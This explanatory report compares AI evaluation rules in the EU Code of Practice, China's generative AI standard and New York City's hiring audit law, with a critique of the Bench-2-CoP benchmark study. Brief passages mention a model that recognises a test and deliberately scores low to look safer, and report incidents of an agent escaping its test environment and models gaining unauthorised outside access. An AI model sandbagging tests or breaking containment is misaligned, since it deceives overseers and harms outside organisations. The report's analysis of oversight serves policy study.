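The code gives benchmark scores a formal role in one place, the rules for treating a model as "similarly safe or safer" than one the company has already assessed. Among other conditions, the new model must score no higher on relevant lightweight benchmarks. If it qualifies, the company may not have to publish a summary of its safety report or give outside evaluators free access after release. Because low scores help a model qualify, one that recognises the test and deliberately does badly could look safer than it is.

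Before release, the company sends the AI Office a report with all relevant evaluation results, an explanation of how it scored them, and at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each evaluation. The samples let officials check whether a test measures what it is said to measure.

Much of the Code concerns matters that no benchmark can measure. Companies must report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days of learning that their model was involved, and a death within ten days. They must also decide who is responsible for managing risk. *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (European Commission, 2026) provides a detailed checklist for this commitment.

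### The legal effect of signing

The Code gives no presumption of conformity, and a provider may rely on it only until a harmonised standard is published. Under its own terms, following the Code is not "conclusive evidence of compliance".

Signing still has a practical advantage. A provider that doesn't follow the Code must show compliance by "alternative adequate means", and the Commission decides whether those means are adequate. A table of benchmark scores would be weak evidence, because it would cover only part of the first duty and wouldn't cover incidents or security.

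For the first year, until 2 August 2026, the AI Office treated signatories that had not yet implemented every commitment as acting in good faith. According to the European Commission, providers of models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

### Enforcement since August 2026

The AI Office can now demand documents, evaluate a model itself, order corrective measures and impose fines (高, 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*). The maximum fine is 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The unit that evaluates models is small for this work, with 36 staff according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026).

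The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). Providers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about Article 55. In September, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier, who had welcomed COMPL-AI two years earlier, warned that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (AFP, quoted in Cornelißen 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

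In October, Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, describes the two incidents behind the investigation. An OpenAI agent escaped its test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, and an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Both companies had already supplied documents voluntarily, but the AI Office reportedly found the documents insufficient.

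Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, did not name the companies. She said the requests dealt with security, external evaluation and how providers monitor the use of their models.

The Act may not cover these incidents. Lawyers cited by Constantin argue that its research exemption excludes testing, and the Act's definition of a general-purpose model does exclude models used for research, development or prototyping before release. But Article 55 expressly includes risks from a model's development, and signatories of the Code have promised to assess risks both before and after release.

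The exemption seems strongest for a model that a company never releases. But the European Commission considers that internal use can count as placing a model on the market if it is essential to a service for others or affects people's rights in the EU. If the lawyers are right, the AI Office will have little authority over some of the most dangerous tests that developers run.

On 4 December, Cyprus News Agency's *Στο μικροσκόπιο ερευνών Κομισιόν οι Anthropic και OpenAI* (2026), citing Reuters and Bloomberg, reported that Anthropic and OpenAI were expected to face EU investigations. This suggests that the October inquiries were preliminary.

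### How Bench-2-CoP classified 194,955 questions

In *Bench-2-CoP*, Prandi, Suriani and colleagues (2025) examined how much of the Code's subject matter common benchmarks cover. They chose five benchmarks from the public documentation of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft and Google, and added the newer Humanity's Last Exam to see whether it did better.

| Benchmark | Questions in the study | What it contains | Most common label |
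|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 115,700 | Exam questions in 57 subjects | Hallucination, 77% |
| BBQ | 58,492 | Situations that invite social stereotypes | Bias, 93% |
| CommonsenseQA | 10,962 | Everyday reasoning | Hallucination, 83% |
| Big Bench Hard | 6,511 | 23 kinds of task that models found difficult | Unreliability, 73% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 2,500 | Difficult questions written by experts | Unreliability, 74% |
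| TruthfulQA | 790 | Questions that invite common misconceptions | Hallucination, 93% |

The researchers took their labels from the Code's lists, using 13 capabilities (what a model can do) and 9 propensities (what it tends to do). A question could receive several labels or none.

Five experts first labelled a sample of 597 questions. The researchers then gave the same sample to three language models and chose Gemini 2.5 Flash, which agreed best with the experts. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

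κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here *p_o* is the observed share of agreement and *p_e* the share expected by chance. If two people agree on 95 per cent of decisions and would agree on 80 per cent by chance, kappa is 0.15/0.20, or 0.75. Gemini's kappa was 0.75 for capabilities and 0.82 for propensities, and it then labelled all 194,955 questions. It did not have to answer them, because the study examined the questions, not model performance.

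| Label | Questions | Average share |
|---|---|---|
| Tendency to hallucinate | 104,640 | 61.6% |
| Lack of performance reliability | 36,258 | 31.2% |
| Discriminatory bias | 56,249 | 17.2% |
| Manipulating, persuading or deceiving | 642 | 0.9% |
| Offensive cyber capabilities | 31 | 0.02% |
| CBRN capabilities | 17 | 0.004% |
| Operating autonomously | 5 | 0.002% |
| Evading oversight; self-replication or self-improvement; automated AI research | 0 | 0% |

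The shares add up to about 136 per cent, and the first three alone to 110 per cent, because a question with several labels counts under each. For example, if all ten questions in a benchmark were labelled "hallucination" and four were also labelled "unreliability", the shares would be 100 and 40 per cent.

The researchers calculated each share separately for the six benchmarks and took the unweighted average, so TruthfulQA's 790 questions count as much as MMLU's 115,700. The abstract describes 61.6 per cent as a share of the questions relevant to regulation, but the figure matches a calculation based on all the questions, including any that received no label.

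Prandi and colleagues conclude that public benchmarks alone cannot provide enough evidence for the risk assessment that the Code requires. They recommend that regulators also use red teaming and monitoring.

### The benchmarks left out

Some of the gaps follow from the choice of benchmarks. The study lists SecureBio among the tests that developers use, and OpenAI and Anthropic had both reported it, but it is not one of the six benchmarks. The researchers also excluded coding benchmarks as less relevant to safety, even though programming skill matters for both cyberattacks and automated AI research.

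Prandi and colleagues studied what developers most commonly disclose. They acknowledge that companies also commission specialised evaluations, often confidentially, from organisations such as METR and Apollo. The zeros therefore show that these six benchmarks do not test for certain capabilities, but not how much testing developers do elsewhere. MMLU scores still provide almost no evidence about loss of control, even if a provider has tested for it in other ways.

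### Training questions counted as test questions

The figure of 115,700 questions for MMLU is far too high. TIB's *Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) dataset* gives the size as 15,908. The public download also includes extra practice questions, and TensorFlow's *hendrycks_test* lists 99,842 of them under "auxiliary_train". Subtracting these from 115,700 leaves 15,858, only 50 fewer than TIB's figure.

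The study almost certainly included MMLU's practice file, which would make up 51 per cent of the study's collection. Developers don't normally report scores on the practice questions. EvalScope, a tool for running benchmarks, scores models on MMLU's separate test questions.

This undermines the claim to have analysed nearly 195,000 benchmark questions. It affects the average shares less, because MMLU counts for only a sixth of each. The average share for hallucination would be about 49 per cent if none of the real MMLU questions belonged under that label, and about 66 per cent if all of them did.

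### Rare labels and the final Code

The agreement scores are little evidence that Gemini applied the rarest labels correctly. At the rates Gemini found, a sample of 597 questions would contain on average about 0.1 on cyberattacks and 0.05 on CBRN weapons, so the experts probably saw neither. Even if Gemini regularly missed such questions, kappa would hardly have changed.

Even quite large errors of this kind need not change the overall conclusion. If there were 170 CBRN questions instead of 17, they would still make up less than 0.1 per cent of the collection. It is also hard to imagine how a multiple-choice exam would test whether a model can copy itself to another computer.

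The study's lists differ slightly from those in the final Code, which has 14 capabilities and 10 propensities. The study leaves out one capability, which could cause persistent and serious infringements of fundamental rights, and merges two propensities, misalignment with human intent and misalignment with human values. Neither difference affects the main results.

A larger difference is that Prandi and colleagues describe the lists as capabilities and propensities that providers must evaluate, whereas the Code lists them as possible sources of risk for providers to consider when identifying risks. A provider therefore doesn't need a benchmark for every item, but it must evaluate the model for each systemic risk it identifies.

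### Wrong exam answers filed as hallucination

A multiple-choice question about which organ produces insulin can be labelled "hallucination", because a model that chooses the liver has given false information. By this reasoning, almost any factual question tests for hallucination, and 88,648 of the MMLU questions received the label.

The model may not know the answer, and the format makes it choose one anyway. It is more worrying when a model invents facts, such as a court case that does not exist, when it could have admitted uncertainty. Prandi and colleagues make a similar criticism and consider TruthfulQA a much better test. They still use the combined count, so the figure of 61.6 per cent is a poor measure of how much benchmarks test for hallucination.

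In Humanity's Last Exam, exactly 1,852 of the 2,500 questions have the label "hallucination", and the same number have the label for a tendency to use capabilities harmfully. Gemini probably attached a standard set of labels to many of the questions, since most are difficult academic ones and the paper's own example is a puzzle about pushing a boulder across a grid. The paper instead takes the count as a sign that the exam gives harmful use a high priority.

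### How manipulation reached 88.2 per cent

The Code does not specify which capabilities and propensities belong to each of its four main risks, so the researchers decided this themselves. For harmful manipulation, they added up five labels:

| Label | Questions |
|---|---|
| Hallucination | 104,640 |
| Discriminatory bias | 56,249 |
| Processing several kinds of media | 9,502 |
| Misalignment | 813 |
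| Manipulating, persuading or deceiving | 642 |
| Total | 171,846 |

Dividing the total by 194,955 gives 88.2 per cent. The total counts labels, so a question with two labels counts twice. More importantly, only 642 of the labels, or 0.3 per cent of the collection, concern manipulation itself. The insulin question counts towards the 88.2 per cent even though it can't show whether a model can talk a voter out of voting.

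The paper concludes that the industry is well equipped to measure misinformation and stereotyping. Its data don't support this, at least for misinformation, because most of the hallucination labels come from exam questions. A provider could also misuse the figure to claim that standard benchmarks already cover manipulation.

Even the low figures for other risks overstate how well the benchmarks cover them. Loss of control has 844 labels, or 0.4 per cent, but 813 of them are for misalignment, and the researchers found that these questions mostly test knowledge of ethical theories. Describing utilitarianism correctly doesn't show that a model will obey an instruction to stop.

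### Safety scores that follow general capability

A benchmark labelled as a safety test can still mostly measure how capable a model is. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) combined each model's results on general benchmarks into a capability score, then checked how closely results on safety benchmarks correlated with that score. Several safety benchmarks, including TruthfulQA, correlated strongly with it, while tests of social bias correlated much less.

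A developer could therefore train a larger model, see its TruthfulQA score rise, and present this as progress on safety. The model may make fewer false statements, which is useful, but the score doesn't show that the developer did anything specific about safety. Under the Code, more capability can also mean more risk, since a model that knows more biology may help someone building a weapon more.

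Later in 2024, the BetterBench project assessed benchmarks against 46 quality criteria. According to Prandi and colleagues' summary, even widely cited benchmarks often lacked clear documentation, maintenance plans or a statement of their limits. An official who receives a score from such a benchmark may be unable to find out what the score measures.

### Evaluations beyond public benchmarks

Developers publish other safety evaluations in system cards, the reports that accompany new models. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compared eight developers' reports with the Code's rules on elicitation. Elicitation means getting the best performance out of a model during a test, for instance by giving it tools, more computing time or further training. The Code requires it because an attacker may try harder than an ordinary user to get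 results.

For Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic reported flexible limits on how long the model could work in cyber evaluations. For some CBRN evaluations, it reported whether the model succeeded at least once in five attempts. If a model succeeds in 20 per cent of independent attempts, its chance of at least one success in five is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67 per cent. A single-attempt test would therefore greatly understate how dangerous the model is when used by an attacker who keeps trying.

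By 2026 developers were also testing agents that could attack computer systems. These tests provide far more direct evidence about cyber offence than the study's 31 questions. They can also harm outsiders if the developer fails to contain the agent, as happened in the incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic.

Developers have also used outside evaluators. OpenAI, for example, described assessments by four organisations in November 2026. The Code requires independent evaluators to have no financial dependence on the company. After release, the company must give enough of them free access to the model's most capable version and to the version with the fewest safeguards, unless the model qualifies as similarly safe or safer. The company may not retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules, and it can normally delay publication of their findings by at most 30 business days.

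The public sees only part of this evidence. The AI Office receives the full safety report, with redactions only where national security law requires them, but the developer may publish a summary without sensitive details. If a system card contains no result for, say, self-replication, readers can't tell whether the developer skipped the test or gave the result only to the AI Office.

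## China's generative AI standard and its question banks

China's national standard for generative AI specifies both the tests and the scores needed to pass, whereas European standards leave the pass mark to each provider. GB/T 45654-2025 took effect on 1 November 2025 and covers services that generate text, images, audio or video for the public. Under its annex, a company writes at least 3,000 test questions, runs samples of them through its model, and compares the results with fixed percentages.

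### From TC260-003 to a national standard

The percentages date from February 2024, when TC260, the national committee for cybersecurity standards, published the technical document TC260-003. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, translated it into English as *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024). A draft national standard followed in May 2024, and the authorities issued the final text in April 2025. Baidu, Alibaba, Huawei and DeepSeek were among those that helped to draft the standard, so some of the companies that take the tests also helped to write the rules.

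CSET's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2026) translates the final standard, which gives much more detail on training data than the earlier version and explains how to check each requirement. But it drops a rule that three senior people, including the company's legal representative, must sign in-house assessment reports. It also drops an instruction for companies to watch for AI that might deceive humans, copy itself or help to create biological weapons.

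The standard is not binding. A commercial catalogue lists *GB/T 45654-2025* as a recommended national standard. Its main text requires at least 90 per cent of a model's output to be free of the listed risks. The percentages for refusing questions have an even weaker status than the main text because they appear only in Annex B, which the Chinese original, State Administration for Market Regulation's *Cybersecurity technology—Basic security requirements for generative artificial intelligence service* (2025), marks as informative. TC260-003 had included the same percentages among its requirements.

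### Filing with the Cyberspace Administration

The binding rules are in the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, a regulation in force since August 2023 and cited here in AGORA's unofficial translation (2023). Article 17 requires providers of services that can influence public opinion or mobilise people to carry out a security assessment and file with the authorities. In practice, this covers most public chatbots. For violations that other laws don't cover, officials can issue a warning or order corrections, and can suspend the service if the provider refuses or the case is serious.

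The Interim Measures do not mention the standard, which came later, and contain nothing like the EU's presumption of conformity. The two are linked in practice because the standard, according to its introduction, supports filing, testing and evaluation, and because it largely describes the documents that companies already had to submit.

*SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*, by Bit Wise, reconstructs how filing worked in 2024 from official documents and interviews with Chinese lawyers. A company submitted a self-assessment report, its service agreement, data labelling rules, blocked keywords and test questions. It also gave officials accounts to test the model before launch. If the officials were dissatisfied, the company adjusted the model and tried again. No company formally failed, but it could be stuck repeating this process for a long time.

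Scholars disagreed about whether to call this a licence. Angela Huyue Zhang cited lawyers who said many firms only had to register their assessments. Matt Sheehan, of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, thought it worked more like licensing, because officials withheld acceptance until they were satisfied. For public chatbots, the rounds of official testing support Sheehan's view.

A company that meets the standard may therefore still not be approved. *China's GenAI Content Security Standard*, an explainer by Bit Wise on the 2024 draft, described compliance as necessary but not sufficient. NetEase, which sells help with filing, reported that provincial offices often wanted higher scores than the document required. It advised clients to write 5,000 to 10,000 questions instead of 2,000, and to show a refusal rate of 97 per cent instead of 95.

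The Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026) reports that 1,245 generative AI services had completed filing by 31 October 2026, about twice the 611 that CEIAS's *Chinese LLMs and the Spillover Effects of Political Alignment* gave for November 2025. Another 955 applications had gone through a simpler registration with local offices, which is available to products that call a model someone else has already filed.

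### Three question banks and their pass marks

Annex A of the standard lists 31 risks in five groups:

- eight under "core socialist values", including inciting subversion, harming the national image, and promoting terrorism, violence or pornography
- nine kinds of discrimination
- five commercial violations, such as infringing intellectual property
- seven violations of other people's rights, such as privacy and reputation
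- two concerning inaccurate or useless answers in sensitive services, such as medical information.

Annex B then describes three banks of questions:

| Bank | Minimum size | What it must cover | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General questions | 2,000 | All 31 risks, with 50 questions on each of the first 17 and 20 on each of the others | 1,000 checked by people and 1,000 by software | At least 90% of answers contain none of the risks |
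| Questions the model should refuse | 500 | The first 17 risks, with 20 questions on each | 300 | At least 95% refused |
| Questions the model should not refuse | 500 | Thirteen subjects, with 20 questions on each | 300 | At most 5% refused |

The 13 subjects in the last bank include China's political system, history, ethnic groups and "heroic martyrs", as well as gender, age and health. A specialised model can skip subjects outside its field, but the company must then move them to the bank of questions the model should refuse.

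All three banks must cover every language and type of content the service offers. The company should update the general bank and the refusal questions at least once a month. It also keeps a library of at least 10,000 keywords, which it updates weekly and can use to filter training data and check answers.

The company can run the tests itself. TC260-003 also allowed it to hire an outside assessor, but industry insiders told Bit Wise in 2024 that almost nobody did. The company writes the marking rules too, because Annex B leaves it to decide how to recognise each risk.

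The 90 per cent pass mark applies to the whole sample, so a model can do very badly on one group of risks and still pass. If a company writes 2,000 general questions, with only the minimum of 20 for each of the seven risks to other people's rights, those 140 questions make up 7 per cent of the bank. A model that answers all of them harmfully and every other question acceptably would score about 93 per cent. COMPL-AI's average had the same weakness, but companies did not need a COMPL-AI score to launch a product.

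### Checks on data, staff and users

Most of the standard covers matters other than the model's answers, including how a company collects training data. The company must check each source before and after collecting from it, and reject the source if more than 5 per cent of its content is "illegal and unhealthy". It must follow open-source licences, keep records of the data it collects itself, and respect website owners' technical instructions not to copy their pages. To use personal information, it needs the consent of the people concerned or another legal basis.

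The annex also sets sampling rules for checking training data. People inspect at least 4,000 items for each type of content, and at least 96 per cent must be acceptable. Software checks at least a tenth of all the data, with a pass mark of 98 per cent. A score for the finished model could not replace these checks, because they test the data.

Other duties concern people and procedures. The same person may not both label a batch of data and review it, and someone must approve every label used for safety training. Users must be able to stop the company from training on what they type, in no more than four clicks if the setting is in a menu. The company also has to handle complaints, check the model for backdoors, and employ enough people to monitor the service. It must repeat its safety assessment after an important update, but the standard doesn't define "important".

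An assessor checks these duties by reading documents, sampling records, trying out the service and interviewing staff. The intellectual property manager, for example, has to show in an interview that they understand the job. GB/T 45654-2025 therefore uses documents and inspections as well as tests, much like the EU's procedure for notified bodies. Under the Chinese standard, however, the assessor may work for the company being assessed.

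The paperwork may be the easier part to fake. Lawyers told Bit Wise that the rules on tracing training data were hard to enforce, and an anonymous technology worker in Beijing thought companies could hide non-compliant data. CSET also doubts that the stricter measures can be enforced, given how quickly Chinese companies release new models.

### Ten draws from the same bank

The refusal test requires at least 300 questions and a 95 per cent refusal rate, so a model passes if it refuses 285 of 300. Suppose a chatbot would refuse 93 per cent of the questions in a very large bank. It should fail, but a random sample may happen to contain fewer of the questions it gets wrong. Its chance of passing is

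P = Σ C(300, *k*) × 0.93^*k* × 0.07^(300−*k*), for *k* from 285 to 300

which is about 0.10, or one draw in ten. If the company draws ten independent samples and reports the best one, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.90^10, or about two in three. Small differences in the true rate matter a great deal:

| True refusal rate | Chance of passing in one draw | Chance of passing at least once in ten |
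|---|---|---|
| 92% | 3% | 26% |
| 93% | 10% | 66% |
| 94% | 28% | 96% |
| 96% | 85% | Over 99% |

The standard doesn't limit how many samples of questions a company can draw. It also doesn't require the company to report failed samples, fix the sample in advance or let someone else choose it. The sample size is only a minimum, so a company that narrowly fails could keep adding questions until it passes.

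Some repeat testing is legitimate. A model with a true refusal rate of 96 per cent meets the requirement but still fails about one draw in seven, and it would be unfair to reject it for bad luck. The standard also encourages companies to retest a model after improving it. Repeat testing becomes a problem when a company draws again without changing the model and keeps only the good result. A log of every draw, with the model version and the date, would let an official distinguish this from retesting after an improvement.

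Redrawing the sample is less useful when the bank is small, because each sample of 300 contains most of a bank that has only the minimum 500 questions. A model that refuses exactly 465 of the 500, and answers the same way each time, passes about one draw in 40 and has only about a 23 per cent chance of passing at least once in ten draws. A company with such a model would do better to rewrite some of the questions.

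NetEase's advice to aim for 97 per cent makes statistical sense. To be 95 per cent confident that its model's true refusal rate is at least 95 per cent, a company needs the model to refuse 292 of 300 questions, or 97.3 per cent, in a single draw. Official testing should also catch some models that passed by luck, since officials can use their own questions.

### The case for fixed numbers

A start-up that reads the standard knows how many questions to write and what score to aim for, unlike a provider of high-risk AI in Europe. Fixed numbers also make treatment more equal, at least on paper, because an official can't easily accept 88 per cent from a large company and demand 95 from a small one. The advantage is smaller in practice because each company writes its own questions and provincial offices have asked for more than the published marks.

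The limit on refusals is the best part of the design. A chatbot that answered every question with "I can't discuss that" would presumably get full marks on the first two banks, because a bare refusal contains none of the 31 risks. But it would fail the third bank, where it may refuse at most 5 per cent of the questions. AIR-Bench, which mostly scores whether models refuse harmful requests, has no such limit.

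But the third bank measures only whether the model answers. The standard directs companies to improve accuracy but sets no score for it beyond the marks for listed risks. A company could count two sentences of official phrases as an answer to a question about Chinese history.

### Questions written by the company under test

A company that writes its own test questions can make them easy without breaking any rule. The required minimums cover 1,130 of the 2,000 questions in the general bank, which leaves the other 870 for the company to choose. It could fill them with mild questions that its model answers well. Even within the required categories, "Should employers reject all women?" is a much easier test of gender discrimination than a request to rank twelve CVs.

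The company can also train its model on the questions. As an example of a good safety measure, the standard describes using a bank of risky questions to "optimize the model" and then retesting it. This is sensible engineering, but the standard doesn't require the company to keep the final assessment questions separate from the training questions. A model could therefore learn to refuse 500 particular sentences but still answer the same requests when they are worded differently. Monthly updates reduce this problem only if the new questions are really different.

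Bit Wise points out that the draft's tests used simple questions and answers, with no jailbreaking, and the final annex keeps that method. The standard separately requires companies to monitor user input for attacks, but tests made of single questions can't show what a persistent user could extract over 20 messages.

Another objection is that the test mixes protection from harm with censorship. CSET concluded in *Cybersecurity Technology*, its translation of the 2024 draft, that the standard mainly aims to stop AI from producing material the Communist Party finds objectionable, including criticism of its monopoly on power. The 31 risks include harming the national image alongside terrorism and pornography, and an accurate account of a massacre might count as a failure. A reader outside China who sees "95 per cent" on a safety report can't tell how much of it reflects each aim. The score may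 still be a fair measure of what Chinese law demands.

Questions are unsuitable for testing some of the 31 risks. The general bank must contain at least 20 questions about one of these, the use of algorithms, data or platforms for monopolistic or unfair competition. But a chatbot's refusal to explain price-fixing doesn't show whether its owner uses customer data to drive out a rival. Promptfoo's questions similarly can't show how police use a camera. The standard also no longer tells companies to look for deception or self-replication by any method, because the drafters removed the passage on them.

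### Chinese chatbots in independent tests

The Cyberspace Administration's notice includes no test scores, so outsiders can't compare their own results with a company's. Several groups have nevertheless tested Chinese models and chatbots, mostly on political subjects.

In *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, Pan and Xu put 145 questions about Chinese politics to nine models, each in 100 separate conversations. When asked in Chinese, Baichuan's model refused about 60 per cent of the time, DeepSeek's 36 per cent, Baidu's Ernie Bot 32 per cent and ChatGLM 10 per cent. The five models from outside China refused between 0 and 2.8 per cent of the time. The gap was much smaller on 30 less sensitive topics, so weaker technology is unlikely to explain all of it.

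These figures don't show that the Chinese models would fail the 95 per cent test. Many of the 145 questions would not belong in a bank of questions to refuse, and three of the four models dated from 2023, before the standard or even TC260-003 existed. The ChatGLM version also predated the Interim Measures. The study does show how differently companies behaved under broadly the same political pressure, but Pan and Xu caution that their comparison doesn't prove that regulation caused the refusals.

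They found a kind of failure that counting refusals would miss. Asked about Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned Nobel Peace Prize laureate, one Chinese model described him as a Japanese scientist known for work on nuclear weapons technology. A grader looking for political content might well accept this answer.

*Characterizing the Implementation of Censorship Policies in Chinese LLM Services* (Ablove, Chandrashekaran and colleagues, 2026) examined complete services instead of models. In March 2025 the researchers sent 80 potentially sensitive queries, each in three written forms, to chatbots from Baidu, DeepSeek, ByteDance, Moonshot and Alibaba, and intercepted the traffic. Much of the blocking came from filters outside the model. The filters on users' questions worked very consistently. Those on answers were less consistent, and some services sent nearly complete answers to the user's computer before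 hiding them.

The standard's content test applies to what the model produces before any further processing, so it doesn't measure these filters. A service with a weak model and a good filter could be safer for its users than its score suggests. The score would be more relevant to someone who downloads the model and runs it without the filter. Woo (2025) reported in the *Wall Street Journal* article *Beijing Worries AI Threatens Party Rule* that much of the censorship disappeared when American researchers did this.

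Live services also vary in how they respond. In August 2025 China Media Project, a research group, asked several chatbots about a protest in the city of Jiangyou that police had broken up by force. Two refused immediately, and DeepSeek began an answer, then deleted it. When the researchers used "soy sauce", a homonym Chinese internet users had substituted for the city's name, Baidu's and Moonshot's chatbots gave some information about the bullying case behind the protest, while DeepSeek still refused.

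A filing can also become outdated as the model changes. China Media Project's *China's Global AI Firewall* reports that the share of test questions DeepSeek's models answered fully in Chinese fell from 52 per cent in December 2024 to 30 per cent in January 2025, and to 2 per cent in the version released in May 2025. The test was small (the last figure represents a single question), but the drop is too large to be chance.

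The evidence is thinner and more mixed on harms that most countries would recognise. Woo reported that researchers outside China found Chinese chatbots often safer in some ways, with less violence and pornography and less risk of steering people towards self-harm. Sheehan told the newspaper that the chatbots could also be easier to jailbreak than American ones when prompted in English. Both findings are plausible for models whose developers prepared for direct questions, mostly in Chinese.

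## New York City's hiring law and the audit reduced to one ratio

In New York City, an employer that relies heavily on hiring software must have an independent auditor report on it every year and must publish the results, whereas a Chinese company can write its own test questions and mark the answers itself. But the city sets no pass mark, and the required audit consists mostly of calculating a ratio that compares how often the software favours applicants of different sexes and races.

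New York City's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection has enforced the hiring law, Local Law 144 of 2021, since July 2023. *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024) describes it as the first law in the world to require bias audits of commercial algorithms.

### Which tools and employers the law covers

The law applies to software that uses machine learning or similar techniques to score, rank or label people who have applied for a job or may be promoted. The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) limits this to cases where the employer relies on the output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or lets it overrule other conclusions, including a person's. The law therefore covers an employer that gives the software's score 40 per cent of the weight and the interview and references 30 per cent each,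 but not one that uses the same software and gives the score and the interview 50 per cent each.

Early screening counts as well as the final decision. Searching a database for people to invite to apply does not, according to the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), a list of questions and answers for employers. An employer that is covered has three duties:

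- It may use the tool only if an independent auditor has completed a bias audit within the past year.
- It must publish a summary on the jobs section of its website, with the number of applicants, the rates and the ratios for each group.
- It must tell applicants who live in the city about the tool at least ten business days before using it. It does not have to offer them another way to apply.

These duties fall on the employer, whereas the EU's AI Act places most duties for hiring software on the company that sells it. Fines run from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day, but Wright and colleagues note that the law doesn't specify whether a violation means a tool, an applicant or a job posting.

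The auditor must not have helped develop or use the tool, and must not work for the employer or the vendor or have a financial interest in either. However, the city does not approve auditors. For *Auditing Work*, Groves, Metcalf and colleagues (2024) interviewed 16 experts and practitioners and learned that some employers had another of their own departments do early audits, which the rule appears to forbid.

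### Selection rates and the impact ratio

A group's selection rate is the share of its applicants whom the software moves forward. The impact ratio compares that rate with the rate of the most selected group:

impact ratio = selection rate of the group / selection rate of the most selected group

Take an invented employer whose software chooses people for interview from 800 applicants. It selects 200 of 400 men (50 per cent) and 180 of 400 women (45 per cent), so the ratio for women is 45/50, or 0.90. The auditor must also calculate the ratios by race, and then for each combination of sex and race:

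| Group | Applicants | Selected | Selection rate | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 400 | 200 | 50% | 1.00 |
| Women | 400 | 180 | 45% | 0.90 |
| White | 400 | 200 | 50% | 1.00 |
| Black | 400 | 180 | 45% | 0.90 |
| White men | 200 | 90 | 45% | 0.82 |
| White women | 200 | 110 | 55% | 1.00 |
| Black men | 200 | 110 | 55% | 1.00 |
| Black women | 200 | 70 | 35% | 0.64 |

The gaps look small when selection rates are calculated separately by race and by sex. Calculating the rates for each combination of race and sex shows that the software selects Black women far less often than Black men or white women, whose high rates had raised the averages for Black applicants and for women.

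The department's example shows the same effect on a smaller scale. The ratio for women is 0.98 and the lowest ratio for any race is 0.84, but the ratio for Native American women is 0.79. Only 17 of the 2,571 applicants are Native American women, and if the software had selected one more of them, their ratio would have been 0.90.

That example also contains a mistake. The table by race shows 204 of 408 Hispanic applicants selected, while the combined table shows 172 of 395. With the combined table's figures, the ratio for Hispanic applicants falls from 0.97 to 0.84. Readers can find the mistake only because the tables include counts as well as ratios.

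For tools that score applicants without selecting anyone, the auditor uses the scoring rate, which is the share of a group that scores above the median of all applicants. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply and 50 of each score above the median, so the impact ratio is 1.00. The ten highest scorers could still all be men, and an employer who interviewed only those ten would interview no women.

### The four-fifths rule as an unofficial pass mark

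The law does not require employers to act on a bad result. In another of the department's examples, a tool that scores applicants for "culture fit" has an impact ratio of 0.33 for Asian women. Under Local Law 144, an employer could publish that figure and keep using the tool, although other laws against discrimination would still apply.

Readers of an audit usually compare its ratios with 0.8. This threshold comes from the four-fifths rule, a guideline under which US federal agencies generally regard a lower ratio as evidence of adverse impact. A practice has adverse impact if it disadvantages a group, whether or not anyone intended it. A low ratio is a reason to investigate, and the employer may be able to justify it by showing that the selection criteria are relevant to the job. A ratio above 0.8 doesn't protect an employer from a lawsuit. In the invented example, both separate ratios are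 0.90, which is above the threshold, but the ratio for Black women is only 0.64.

The ratio also does not reflect sample size. Selecting 4 of 10 women and 5 of 10 men gives 0.80, as does selecting 4,000 of 10,000 women and 5,000 of 10,000 men, but only the first gap could easily be due to chance.

Federal support for the rule may be weakening. *AI Hiring Lawsuits Shaping Employment Law* (Mills, 2026) reports a June 2026 federal memo arguing that enforcement against adverse impact contradicts Title VII, the main federal law on discrimination at work. New York City has its own Human Rights Law, which a separate city commission enforces.

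### What the ratio leaves out

The required audit covers only sex and race. Software that rejected every applicant over 50, or everyone with a gap in their CV due to illness, could still have perfect ratios.

The audit also doesn't examine whether the tool can identify good employees. Software that picked applicants at random would have excellent ratios, because with many applicants it would select every group at about the same rate.

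The audit also leaves out recruiters' decisions. If the software passes 100 people to a recruiter who then interviews only the men, the software's selection rates do not change. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) points out that the rules also let the auditor decide how to get access to the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it.

An auditor may also leave out the ratio for any group that makes up less than 2 per cent of the data, although the summary must still give the group's numbers and the reason. In the audits that Wright and colleagues collected, employers had omitted 20 per cent of the ratios on this ground, mostly for Indigenous groups. A percentage is a poor test of whether a group is too small to measure. Among the 168 applicants in the "culture fit" example, a group of four is too large to exclude, but in an audit of 100,000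 people the auditor could exclude a group of 1,900.

Many applicants also don't state their sex or race. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, analysed all 116 audits they could find from July 2023 to early November 2024, and 83 per cent of these lacked such information for some applicants. The researchers calculated how much this could matter. If a group has *a* known applicants, of whom the tool selected *s*, and *x* applicants are unknown, then the group's true selection rate lies between

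s / (a + x) and (s + x) / (a + x)

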